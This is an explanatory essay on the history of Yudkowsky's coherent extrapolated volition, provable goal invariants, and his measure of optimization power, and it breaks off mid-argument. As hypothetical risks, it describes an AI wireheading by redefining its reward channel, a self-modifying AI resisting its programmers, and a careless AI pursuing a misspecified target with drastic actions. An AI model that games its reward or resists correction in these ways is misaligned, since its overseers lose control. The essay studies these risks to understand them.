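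The AI in this post would make the decision that extrapolated humanity would make, including any decision to rewrite the AI's own code. Yudkowsky explicitly denied that it would have a constant utility function telling it to do what extrapolated humanity would decide. Unlike a machine with a fixed utility function over outcomes, the AI can therefore change its preferences among outcomes, while its relation to humanity stays fixed.

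Yudkowsky had been less certain in June 2002, when he asked whether a mature AI should model a moral system or be one. He leaned towards an AI that respected people's freedom but also had a morality of its own. The AI he described in 2004 still embodies a moral system rather than just consulting a model of one, but that system is meant to be humanity's.

### What survived from the 2001 design

Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that he could see the foundations of the new model in his earlier work. He did not say which parts of that work correspond to which parts of the model, so the pairings in this table are an interpretation.

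| Part of the 2001 design | Nearest equivalent in 2004 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| External referent: Friendliness as something outside the AI that its description approximates | What humanity would decide after extrapolation | Kept, with a definition added |
| Programmer affirmation: the programmers' statements as evidence | Predictions from models of everyone's minds | Replaced, though a young AI can still call a programmer |
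| Shapers: the causes behind people's moral views | The human psychology that the extrapolation passes through, including moral argument | Kept, but drawn from all of humanity directly |
| Causal validity: repairing the AI by checking it against the intentions that caused it | The initial dynamic's power to rewrite itself | Power to replace the design kept; check against the programmers' intentions dropped from the essay and revived in 2005 |
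| Superposition of all humans | Coherence | Kept and widened |

The superposition comes from a late section of *Creating Friendly AI*, in which Yudkowsky pictured each person's preferences as a cloud in a space of possible events. When the AI overlays everyone's clouds, selfish preferences form a thin haze because each centres on a different person, while altruistic preferences overlap and build up. He compared the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser, and used the laser again in 2004. In 2001 he wanted the AI to rely on traits that nearly all humans share and to leave out the programmers' personal beliefs, whereas CEV extrapolates whole individuals, with their beliefs and their effects on one another.

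Replacing programmer affirmation removed the dependence on a few people's honesty, but it made the AI's task much harder. An AI running CEV has to predict how billions of minds would change, and it needs a workable concept of a human mind before it can begin. The AI in the 2001 design could begin with what its programmers typed.

### From correcting errors to proving that a target stays fixed

In June 2002 Yudkowsky was tentatively ready to call his 2001 design "structurally inescapable". He meant that the AI should recognise anything he could imagine going wrong as a fallible programmer's mistake. In a conversation he invented to illustrate this, a programmer tells an AI called Aileen that if her creators are horrified by what she is doing, they have probably built her incorrectly. Aileen objects that an AI with faulty foundations would still think itself right. They agree on a different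 reason for caution, that people can probably recover if an AI wrongly gives way to its programmers but not if it wrongly resists them.

By May 2004 Yudkowsky wanted a stricter guarantee, and in the chat quoted on the mailing list he described an AI that obeys its invariant "deductively (not probabilistically)" and builds only successors that it can prove will also obey the invariant. The proof would cover what the AI controls almost completely, such as its own transistors, but not the effects of its actions on the outside world, which remain uncertain.

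A later essay of his, *What I Think, If Not Why*, gives a sense of the scale. The guarantee should survive a billion self-modifications in a row. If each modification carries a separate risk of corrupting the target, and the total risk is to stay below 1%, the risk from each one must be below about:

0.01 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹¹

That is one in 100 billion, which nobody could establish by testing. If anyone could find a proof that applied to every rewrite, it would keep small risks from accumulating and answer Goertzel's fear that an AI's values would drift.

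In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness as an invariant that a self-improving optimizer provably obeys. He then explained how such a proof could be useless. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, maximizes the signal it receives through a reward channel. A self-improving version might provably keep this aim and still wirehead, by redefining the reward channel as a counter inside itself.

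Yudkowsky therefore added the problem of turning a human intention into an invariant. He wanted the AI to examine the whole chain of causes behind its own creation and report anything that a human would call a mistake. This was the main idea of causal validity semantics, which in 2001 was meant to let an AI repair itself. Now it would also verify the target that the proof was going to protect. He had not worked out how to do this, and suggested that the AI might reach 90% confidence in the result. A 10% chance of faithfully preserving the wrong target is much larger than the risks he wanted to allow in the hardware, so the initial dynamic's ability to revise itself would still matter a great deal.

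### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered the new theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "mistaken", but he thought it would probably have no effect on the future. He expected richer groups, such as Google or the US Department of Defense, to build advanced AI before the Institute did, and he thought the government would take over the Institute's project if the Institute got there first. If the AI found no coherent volition and shut down, nothing would stop others from building a different one.

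Yudkowsky's essay offers only a partial answer to this. A fair starting point might give careful teams less reason to fight over the first superintelligence, but it does nothing about teams that are careless or want power for themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would be no worse off if the programmers stopped the AI, but Hibbard argued that humanity would then still face machines built by others.

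Hibbard also asked what values would guide the AI while it was learning enough to extrapolate humanity's. He doubted that it could become intelligent without reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats behaviour that earns rewards, and rewards already express values. Yudkowsky had left the technical side out of the essay. The objection still holds, because his rule that a young AI should stop and call a programmer covers what it should do when confused but does not explain what motivates it the rest of the time.

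Hibbard also complained of an apparent double standard. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI trained to make people happy might settle for tiny smiling faces, yet relied on his own AI to recognise when people would scream in protest. In June 2006 Yudkowsky replied that seeing the difference would not make an AI care about it. The AI does not receive its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing, he wrote, because "The AI *is* the code." This answers the suggestion that greater intelligence would fix Hibbard's design, but it does not explain how programmers would make CEV refer to real human minds, the framework problem that Yudkowsky had already called the hardest.

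Hibbard's objection that history has no final state is easier to answer. Yudkowsky mentioned "final dynamics", but he did not expect humanity to use CEV forever. He hoped it would provide emergency first aid and then let people take over by voting directly, once they were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions.

Hibbard also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem stood in the way of a provable invariant. The theorem shows that any consistent mathematical system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but not that the safety of a particular design is one of them, and designers can choose a design with a proof in mind. A related theorem is a bigger obstacle. It shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, and an AI that trusts its successors' proofs may need to prove something close to that. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this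 by suggesting a proof that the AI is stable if ordinary arithmetic is consistent.

### If human wishes do not converge

Hibbard, like many other readers, doubted that any amount of computing power would make humanity's volitions converge. Yudkowsky answered that "coherent" meant that the AI should act only on the parts of those volitions that agree and keep the other options open, and that he had never predicted that people would agree about everything.

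Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect some agreement. He argued that many disputes depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would reduce, and that hatreds cancel out because people hate one another, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. If the first definition of "want" produced nothing coherent, he would allow the AI to try a few others, such as extrapolating further or doing the steps in a different order. But it should not search through every possible definition until one gave an answer, and "humanity wants nothing in this sense" had to remain a possible result.

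These replies make disagreement less dangerous, but CEV could still end up doing very little, as Yudkowsky accepted. The AI might only be able to say with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposal, and he thought that might be enough for emergency aid.

A coherent result could also be cruel. Hatreds cancel out when two groups hate each other equally, but not when 80% of people agree to mistreat the other 20%. Yudkowsky himself imagined a selfish majority voting to exclude everyone else from the extrapolation. When a reader, Christian Rovner, said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic. He thought doing so would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. The only protection he offered was a check such as the Last Judge.

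### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky later concluded that nobody should try CEV first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site he wrote for, presents it as a possible goal for a project's second advanced AI. The first should probably be a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited tasks rather than an open-ended mission. CEV is recursive, and even phrases such as "know more" depend on human judgement, so programmers might first have to build an AI that can learn what people mean by their instructions, then instruct it to carry out CEV.

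The page keeps the original approach to disagreement. If people coherently want to avoid being killed by a paperclip-making AI but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI acting on their extrapolated volition should save them and leave the toppings alone. If an extrapolation showed no agreement even about survival, the programmers should suspect that they had defined volition badly.

Arbital goes further than the 2004 essay in addressing the problem of a selfish majority. The extrapolated volition of the project's contributors could approve or reject the result for all of humanity, but not edit it. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors' volition also rejected the second result, the AI would shut down. Yudkowsky's earlier principle of equal votes gave contributors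 no such veto. A commenter on the page questioned that principle, arguing that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, and so might not prevent conflict.

The page also suggests combining people's volitions through Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each participant has limited influence and can spend more of it on what matters most to them. A small group that cared strongly about animals could then protect them from a mostly indifferent majority. But in a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, negotiations start from a lottery in which any participant might become dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if all the others would create that best future, the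 lottery is worth:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future is worth 0, so the majority would do better to give the 1% everything in return for a promise not to harm them. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

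## What an optimization process is and how its power is measured

Yudkowsky developed the idea of an optimization process in essays on Overcoming Bias in 2007 and 2008. Such a process steers the future into a small set of outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. The definition requires a set of possible outcomes and a ranking of them, but no one has to want the top-ranked outcomes.

A preference ordering specifies which of any two outcomes ranks higher, or that the two are tied. In the ordering A < B ~ C < D ~ E, D and E are tied at the top, B and C are tied below them, and A is at the bottom. The ordering does not record how much better D is than B, so it contains less information than a utility function.

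The target also has to be small. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways of arranging those atoms would make a vehicle. Even if someone only shuffled the parts of the air conditioner, nearly every result would be a car without working air conditioning. The Corolla is optimized because its designers had to find one of the very rare arrangements that work at all. It is still not optimal, since a few arrangements would be faster or safer.

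### The Outcome Pump, natural selection and Deep Blue

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If a user chooses heads and flips a coin connected to the device, the user will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails.

The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. This lets the user aim for as much of something as possible without knowing the maximum. For a machine that pays out money, the user might set the chance of a reset at 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The odds of getting $100 rather than $10 are then ten times what they were before.

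In Yudkowsky's main example, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump cannot process English, so the user selects the mother's body with a photograph and a scanner and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The Pump has a regret button that almost always triggers a reset, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

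The Pump has no understanding, so it cannot have misunderstood anything. It filters futures by distance, but the user cares about much more than that. Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 to stress that the example is not about an AI.

Natural selection also steers without understanding. Here the ranking is by how well organisms reproduce, and almost no random arrangement of molecules reproduces at all. When Yudkowsky explained this to general audiences, someone usually objected that creationists also argue that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He replied that creationists are right about the box but overlook selection, which preserves rare helpful changes so that they accumulate over billions of years.

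The third example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which the computer has won. Predicting which position, or which moves will lead there, is much harder. In billiards, by contrast, predicting where the balls will stop normally requires working out every collision. Yudkowsky thought it useful to call a process an optimizer when its outcome is easier to predict than the steps that lead to it.

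### When the label helps

A stone that rolls to the bottom of a hill could be described as optimizing for low altitude. Robin Hanson raised the general problem in a comment on *Optimization*, pointing out that any behaviour might count as optimizing something unless the range of plausible preferences is narrow enough.

Yudkowsky replied that the label has to help with prediction. He used a principle called minimum message length, under which a good explanation shortens the total message needed to describe both the explanation and the observations. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, he imagined someone flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking string. Explaining the result by saying that a mind wanted exactly that string makes the message longer, because specifying what the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips directly, and the mind has to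 be described too.

A shorter message is not enough to show that a system has preferences if a simpler explanation would shorten it just as much. "The coin always lands heads" predicts the same flips as "the coin wants to land heads," without giving the coin a preference. Preferences explain more when disturbing a system makes its next steps hard to predict but leaves its destination easy to predict. An asteroid pushed off course stays on its new course, while a tiger follows when its prey runs and waits below when its prey climbs a tree. "The tiger is trying to eat me" covers all these responses, but a list of the tiger's movements would need a new entry for each escape route.

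Yudkowsky acknowledged that this test depends on what the observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict human brains the way people predict machines, without needing to refer to what humans want. Humans would still be steering the future, so the test shows only whether the label is useful to a particular observer.

A system that only cycles is not an optimization process. In evolution, one variant of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. If these are the only three possibilities, no ranking fits, because each variant would have to rank above itself. The population keeps changing without getting closer to any outcome. Yudkowsky made an exception for cases where the intermediate steps are valuable in themselves.

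A reader, Lara Foster, thought this might disqualify people too. Her example was a man who gives up a precarious life for a secure job, finds security boring and wants uncertainty again. Nick Tarleton replied that the man's preferences don't form a real cycle, because he judges his options at different times and in different circumstances. Another reader pointed out that a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a book every few hours would be foolish to choose the same thing every time. In both cases a consistent ranking may exist, but it has to be a ranking of whole sequences of events. Yudkowsky conceded that neither humans nor natural selection have consistent utility functions, so calling them optimization processes is an approximation.

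### Counting outcomes at least as good

Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power compares the outcome a process reached with everything that could have happened. It requires a preference ordering and a weight for each possible outcome. If the outcomes are separate and finite in number, each can have the same weight. The calculation then adds up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, divides by the total weight, and takes the logarithm:

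optimization power = −log₂ (weight of outcomes at least as good ÷ weight of all outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits. Each additional bit lets the process hit a target half the size, so twenty bits is enough to hit a target containing about one in a million of the possible outcomes.

Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes with equal weights, and a process reaches one that ranks 1,024th from the top. These figures are an illustration and not Yudkowsky's. The share of outcomes at least as good is 1,024 / 1,048,576, or 1 in 1,024, and the process has exerted:

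−log₂ (1/1,024) = 10 bits

The very best outcome would have scored 20 bits and the worst would have scored zero.

The Outcome Pump fits this measure especially well because each outcome has a natural weight, which is its probability with the time machine switched off. Forcing a fair coin to land heads takes one bit. Yudkowsky specified that the time machine will break down first if the requested outcome is too unlikely, which limits the Pump's power. If a breakdown happens in one future in a billion, a wish with the same probability would come true only about half the time. The Pump could therefore reliably exert only a little under 30 bits.

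A positive score does not prove that anything is steering. In a long ranking without ties, a random choice has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring at least one bit, a 1 in 4 chance of scoring at least two, and so on. If *u* is the share of outcomes at least as good as the chosen one, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score is:

−∫₀¹ log₂ u du = 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimization process. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this depends on what such a process would have achieved. If any optimizer that might be present would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The observer needs to compare how likely the result is with an optimizer and without one.

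Yudkowsky connected the measure to entropy, the physical measure of disorder. He imagined a switch that determines whether the world survives. Someone who forces the switch into the right position without knowing how it was set removes one bit of uncertainty, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the world has become more orderly in the ways people care about, though its total entropy has not fallen. If people cared equally about every detail of the universe, they would gain nothing by moving disorder around.

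The same counting works for plans if the observer knows the probabilities and has a utility function as well as a ranking. The observer then calculates what share of possible plans have at least as much expected utility as the chosen one. If the planner understands the situation better than the observer, the observer will underestimate the planner's power. Yudkowsky wrote that the main sign of this would be that the planner's plans keep turning out better on average than the observer expected.

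### Choosing the weights

If the million or so outcomes in the earlier example are not equally likely to begin with, and the best 1,024 together have one sixteenth of the total weight, the process's score falls from 10 bits to 4, even though it reaches the same outcome and the ranking hasn't changed. The score therefore depends as much on the choice of weights as on what the process did.

When Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader asked how he would choose the weights, since real outcomes are rarely separate, countable items. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a partial answer, which is that each outcome's weight should reflect how likely it would be without optimization. This suits the Outcome Pump, because its user can switch it off, but it is harder to apply to evolution or a human being.

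In 2012, contributors to LessWrong discussed this difficulty. One asked what it would mean for a process to be absent, since it might never have existed or its material might be present but inactive, and each possibility could give different weights. Another suggested replacing the process's output with random noise. For an AI that affects the world only through a network cable, this would give equal weight to every signal it could send. One could also use this approach to compare an evolved genome with a random string of DNA.

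The contributor who had raised the problem objected that random noise can do a lot of damage. Almost any driver would look powerful compared with a car whose controls move at random, which jerks around and hits things, but not compared with a car that stays still. The contributor's opponent replied that a car is a special case because engineers built it to have large physical effects, whereas random text on a screen usually does nothing.

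Another problem with the weights shows up in a program that prints the smallest whole number it can, which is always 0. If its printer can handle ten digits, there are 10¹⁰ possible numbers and the program scores about 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores about 66 bits, although its task is no harder. The extra bits come from the larger numbers that the new printer could print but the program would never choose.

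### Rare results and hard problems

Shane Legg pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it. Without anything to guide the search, a larger target in a smaller space can be almost impossible to find.

A reader named Toby gave an extreme example. One program has to output 10 million bits in which every bit matches its neighbours, and another has to output 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first problem, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings play as pleasant songs, so the second problem scores lower, even though anyone can solve the first with a few lines of code.

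Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because people see the short program at once and don't notice the work their minds did to find it. Someone who could only submit strings and learn whether each was right would find that problem harder than the song. His measure starts from random guessing, and he thought that what impresses people depends in a more complicated way on how humans search. For example, Deep Blue's programmers had to write the program only once, but the program has to find good moves in every game.

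The reply shows that the measure is consistent, but also that it reveals little about how sophisticated a method is. A reader of *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong post from May 2012, made this point with two problems. The first is to find the number that must be added to a given number to reach a required total. The second is to find true-or-false values that give a long logical formula a required result. The problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and the measure then gives both solutions the same score. Yet subtraction solves the first immediately, while nobody has found a method for the second whose running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the length of the formula.

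The number of bits also does not measure the size of a process's effect, so a low score does not mean the process is harmless. An AI that only has to stop a coin from landing heads can exert at most about one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds an enormous power plant around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

### Intelligence as efficient optimization across domains

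Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth or political power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. A reader called Nominull noted that if intelligence were the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful but not less intelligent. Optimization power is the ability to shape the world, and intelligence is the efficient use of time, computing power, memory, senses and limbs to do so. If the man could still get whatever he wanted without limbs, he would have to be very intelligent.

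Exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and picks the best, is another reason to consider resources. Tim Tyler observed that it usually wins if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts. In the 2012 discussion, a defender of the measure replied that the score depends on the outcome a system actually reaches. An AI whose search takes ten years scores nothing if someone destroys it after one. A critic largely accepted this. But the score then measures the program, its hardware and its circumstances together, rather than the program alone.

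Dividing by resources also kept natural selection from looking as intelligent as a human engineer. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took millions of species and billions of years. Yudkowsky thought engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would do far better.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He included "cross-domain" because efficiency alone would let a very narrow machine count as intelligent. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds. Humans can learn to build both, and might build a dam with a honeycomb structure for strength. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but could not have stopped him from kicking it off the table. Yudkowsky did not require intelligence to work in every possible universe, because most are too disordered for any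 mind to learn anything.

Hanson accepted that resources matter but thought dividing by them made little sense. He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output changes with each input. An economist might ask how much more a factory would produce with another worker or machine, and Hanson thought researchers could ask similar questions about minds.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that dividing bits of optimization by the computing used was "a very naive method". He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion calculations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but they may not be equally well designed. An 80-bit target is about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times smaller than a 40-bit target, and the second mind hits it with only twice the computing. Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle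 for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

He also had doubts about Hanson's alternative. Production functions work best with inputs and outputs that people can add up and exchange, such as hours of labour or tonnes of steel. It isn't obvious how to quantify the inputs or output of an essay that draws on a thousand memories. Economists can use market prices to compare unlike things, but people set those prices, and if their judgement is foolish, the prices will be wrong. A definition of intelligence that relied on prices would therefore assume that part of the system was already making intelligent judgements.

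Yudkowsky did not think anyone could calculate optimization power exactly for a real problem outside small, formal domains. He regarded it as an ideal, like a perfect calculation of expected utility, that practical tests could approximate. He still preferred it to an IQ test, which he compared to the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by how well it matched the abilities of an average pigeon.

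### Inferring preferences and power together

Someone watching an unfamiliar machine has to work out both what it is steering towards and how well it steers from the same evidence. If a mind would trade one unit of memory for two units of processing power, that choice could mean either that it values processing power only half as much as memory or that it is bad at using processing power.

Yudkowsky proposed treating this like any other scientific inference. The observer uses some of the evidence to estimate the machine's preferences, uses those preferences to estimate its power, and then predicts what it will do next. The improvement in prediction has to outweigh the added complexity of assuming a mind with unknown preferences. In his reply to Hanson, he added that most things people call optimizers keep the same preferences for much longer than it takes to observe them. Members of the same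 class, such as humans, also tend to have similar preferences, so an observer does not have to infer each one's preferences from scratch.

Inferring a system's preferences from its behaviour works well for a chess program that someone can watch for hundreds of games, but less well for a machine that behaves differently once its circumstances change, because the evidence comes only from the old circumstances. Sometimes an observer can recognise optimization without knowing its purpose. Yudkowsky imagined finding alien cables made of a superconductor that carries large currents at high temperatures. Anyone could see that the cables were an excellent way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens used it for.

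### Domains that nobody can control

Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* thought Yudkowsky paid too little attention to the domain. Intelligence makes no difference in fair roulette, a small one in blackjack and a large one in chess or Go. In some domains, the best outcomes may also be impossible to reach.

A score based only on outcomes can count luck as optimization. A roulette player who bets on one of 37 numbers and wins has reached a 1-in-37 outcome, worth about 5.2 bits, through luck alone. Yudkowsky's method of counting plans avoids this. For a fixed stake, every bet on a fair wheel has the same expected return, so all plans are at least as good as the one the player chose, and the score is zero.

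This answers the objection about luck, but a low score can still mean either that the player is weak or that the domain leaves nothing to control. *How to measure optimisation power* raised a similar worry about an AI that finds a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better. A reader replied that this happens because the problem leaves little room for improvement. But then the number of bits alone is not enough to estimate how much an AI could change.

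### Attempts to include utility in 2012

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and this caused trouble when the LessWrong contributors tried to apply the measure to gambles. One of them used an example of eight equally likely states with utilities from 0 to 7. A system exerts 3 bits if it brings about the state with utility 7, 2 bits for utility 6, and 1 bit for utility 4.

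Suppose a system has an even chance of producing the state worth 7 or the state worth 4. Averaging their scores gives 2 bits, the same as for the state worth 6. If the utility of the best state rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than the state worth 6. But the ranking of the eight states does not change, so a simple average of bits still gives the gamble the same score as the state worth 6.

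Later that year, another discussion turned from rankings to expected utility. One suggestion was to compare the option the agent chose with the average of all its options and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary:

score = (expected utility of chosen option − average expected utility) ÷ standard deviation

If an agent has four options worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. Choosing the best option gives a score of about 1.34. Doubling every utility or adding 100 to each would leave the score unchanged, as it should. But the method needs a list of the agent's options, so we again have to ask what the process could have done instead.

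None of these proposals became a standard. In the May 2012 discussion, one reader pointed to a formal definition of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over environments generated by random programs. This measure covers many domains, but nobody can compute it, and it still needs a rule for weighting the environments.

### Formal measures in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved towards measuring goal-directedness, or how far a system's behaviour serves a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that the agent used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In effect, the score is:

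(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (achievable performance − random performance)

The tests take place in Blocksworld, a simulated environment where an agent performs tasks such as building towers of a given height. This requires several skills, including measuring each block accurately. Suppose random building earns 2 points and an agent earns 6. If its skills would have allowed it to earn 10, it gained 4 of the 8 points available above random, so it scores 0.5. If they would have allowed only 6, it scores 1. Its optimization power would be the same in both cases because the outcome is the same. The newer score better shows whether an agent is trying as hard as it can, but someone has to measure its abilities first. A score above 1 shows that the researchers underestimated those abilities.

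Other researchers, like Yudkowsky, use prediction as the test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 measure based on how well a proposed utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. According to the paper, experimenters can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone if the agent sees everything, acts perfectly, generalises perfectly to new environments and faces any test they design. Real agents don't meet these conditions. An agent that walks away from the exit of a maze may not want to leave, or it may have a wrong map. The paper therefore assesses behaviour against the agent's internal beliefs as well as against the facts.

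*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only shows how well a formal model fits a system. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2008 that whether to describe something as an optimizer depends on the observer. But some descriptions fit much better than others, and a strong chess program will beat its opponents whichever formal model the observer prefers.

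The utility function remains one of the standard ways to describe an agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents an agent as an expected utility maximizer whose utility function applies to whole histories. It sets this beside another picture in which the agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution *g* over what it will observe. The two are connected by:

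u(τ) = Σ log g(xₜ)

Here τ is a history and xₜ is what the agent observes at time *t*. Suppose *g* gives a warm room a probability of 90% and a cold room 10%. With logarithms to base 2, each warm observation lowers the utility by about 0.15 and each cold one by about 3.32, so the agent acts to keep the room warm. The distribution *g* describes what the agent aims for, while the weights in Yudkowsky's measure describe what would happen without the agent. A powerful optimizer produces outcomes that are likely under *g* but would be rare without it.

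*Math for AI safety* notes that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Yudkowsky's measure cannot supply one, because it starts from a ranking of outcomes that is either given or inferred from behaviour.

### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. One of its online supplements, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, describes intelligence as the work of predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, a stock market predicts prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards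 checkmate, though neither works like a human brain.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If the reward is simply the probability the forecaster gave to the right answer, exaggeration pays. Claiming 100% earns 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% earns:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

(They give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Rewarding the logarithm of the probability removes the temptation. In base 2, an honest forecaster then scores about −0.72 on average, one who claims 90% scores about −0.79, and one who claims 100% receives an infinite penalty when wrong. The total score is also the same whether the forecaster predicts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground separately or together. As minds get better at prediction, they tend to agree, because they are all predicting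 the same world.

Steering has no such standard, since two equally skilled generals can fight for opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the theorem implies that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Evidence can correct the probabilities, so they converge as they become more accurate, but the utility function can be anything.

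In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. If he then refuses to buy them cheaply from a rabbit who can jump higher, he loses grapes he would have enjoyed. His failure to reach them has distorted his prediction of how they taste. A mind that works well keeps predicting outcomes distinct from steering toward them, though separate components need not do the two jobs. Good prediction also requires steering, because a scientist trying to predict the physical world has to plan experiments and find stronger magnets when the first ones fail.

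This account is narrower than the one from 2008. Natural selection and the Outcome Pump steer without predicting anything, so they are optimization processes but have only one of the two abilities that make up intelligence. The newer account also makes clearer why two observers can agree on how well a machine predicts but disagree on how well it steers. If Alice loves pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, then ending up with a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Any score for steering, in bits or otherwise, requires knowing which outcome the person wanted.

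## How the new picture changed the argument about risk

### From precaution to warning

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky discussed a scenario he called the Devil's Contract, in which someone gets exactly what they asked for and regrets it. A sceptic takes a short definition of Friendliness and describes an AI that follows it with terrible results, such as turning the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky called these scenarios "mostly anthropomorphic" because he thought people feared them mainly from imagining machines as too much like humans. He argued that the story works on an audience only because everyone, including the sceptic, can tell that the AI is behaving badly, and that people use complex mental machinery to make that judgement. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood this machinery, he wrote, they might not need to compromise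 its design.

Yudkowsky later said that in 2001 he was recommending Friendly AI only to be on the safe side. But in 2004, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* warned that a careless project would tile the solar system with smiley faces or reward counters. That December, he wrote that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

Yudkowsky warned against anthropomorphism throughout this period, but the conclusion he drew from it changed. In 2001 the warning was mostly reassuring, because selfishness and rebellion are products of human evolution and an AI need not have them. From 2004 it was mostly alarming, because an AI need not have kindness or common sense either, since these also evolved in humans.

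Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he saw what his 1997 design would have done. His mailing-list posts are consistent with that date. He wrote that even after he took up Friendly AI, he had not really believed he could fail, much as a teenager without a seat belt does not really believe in car accidents. His insight into optimization made failure real to him, and he decided that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. When he tried to explain "the smallness of the target in the search space" to other AI developers, they asked how he could be sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

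In the comments, Shane Legg called this strategy risky. He thought anyone working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Another reader replied that there is no point in being first to a bad outcome. Which of them is right depends largely on how likely a careless project is to succeed by luck.

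### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's writings from 2004 to 2008 contain an argument that this chance is very small:

1. An optimizer can in principle steer towards any outcome, whether or not it is good for people.
2. If the optimizer is powerful, people will like the result only if its target is close to what they value.
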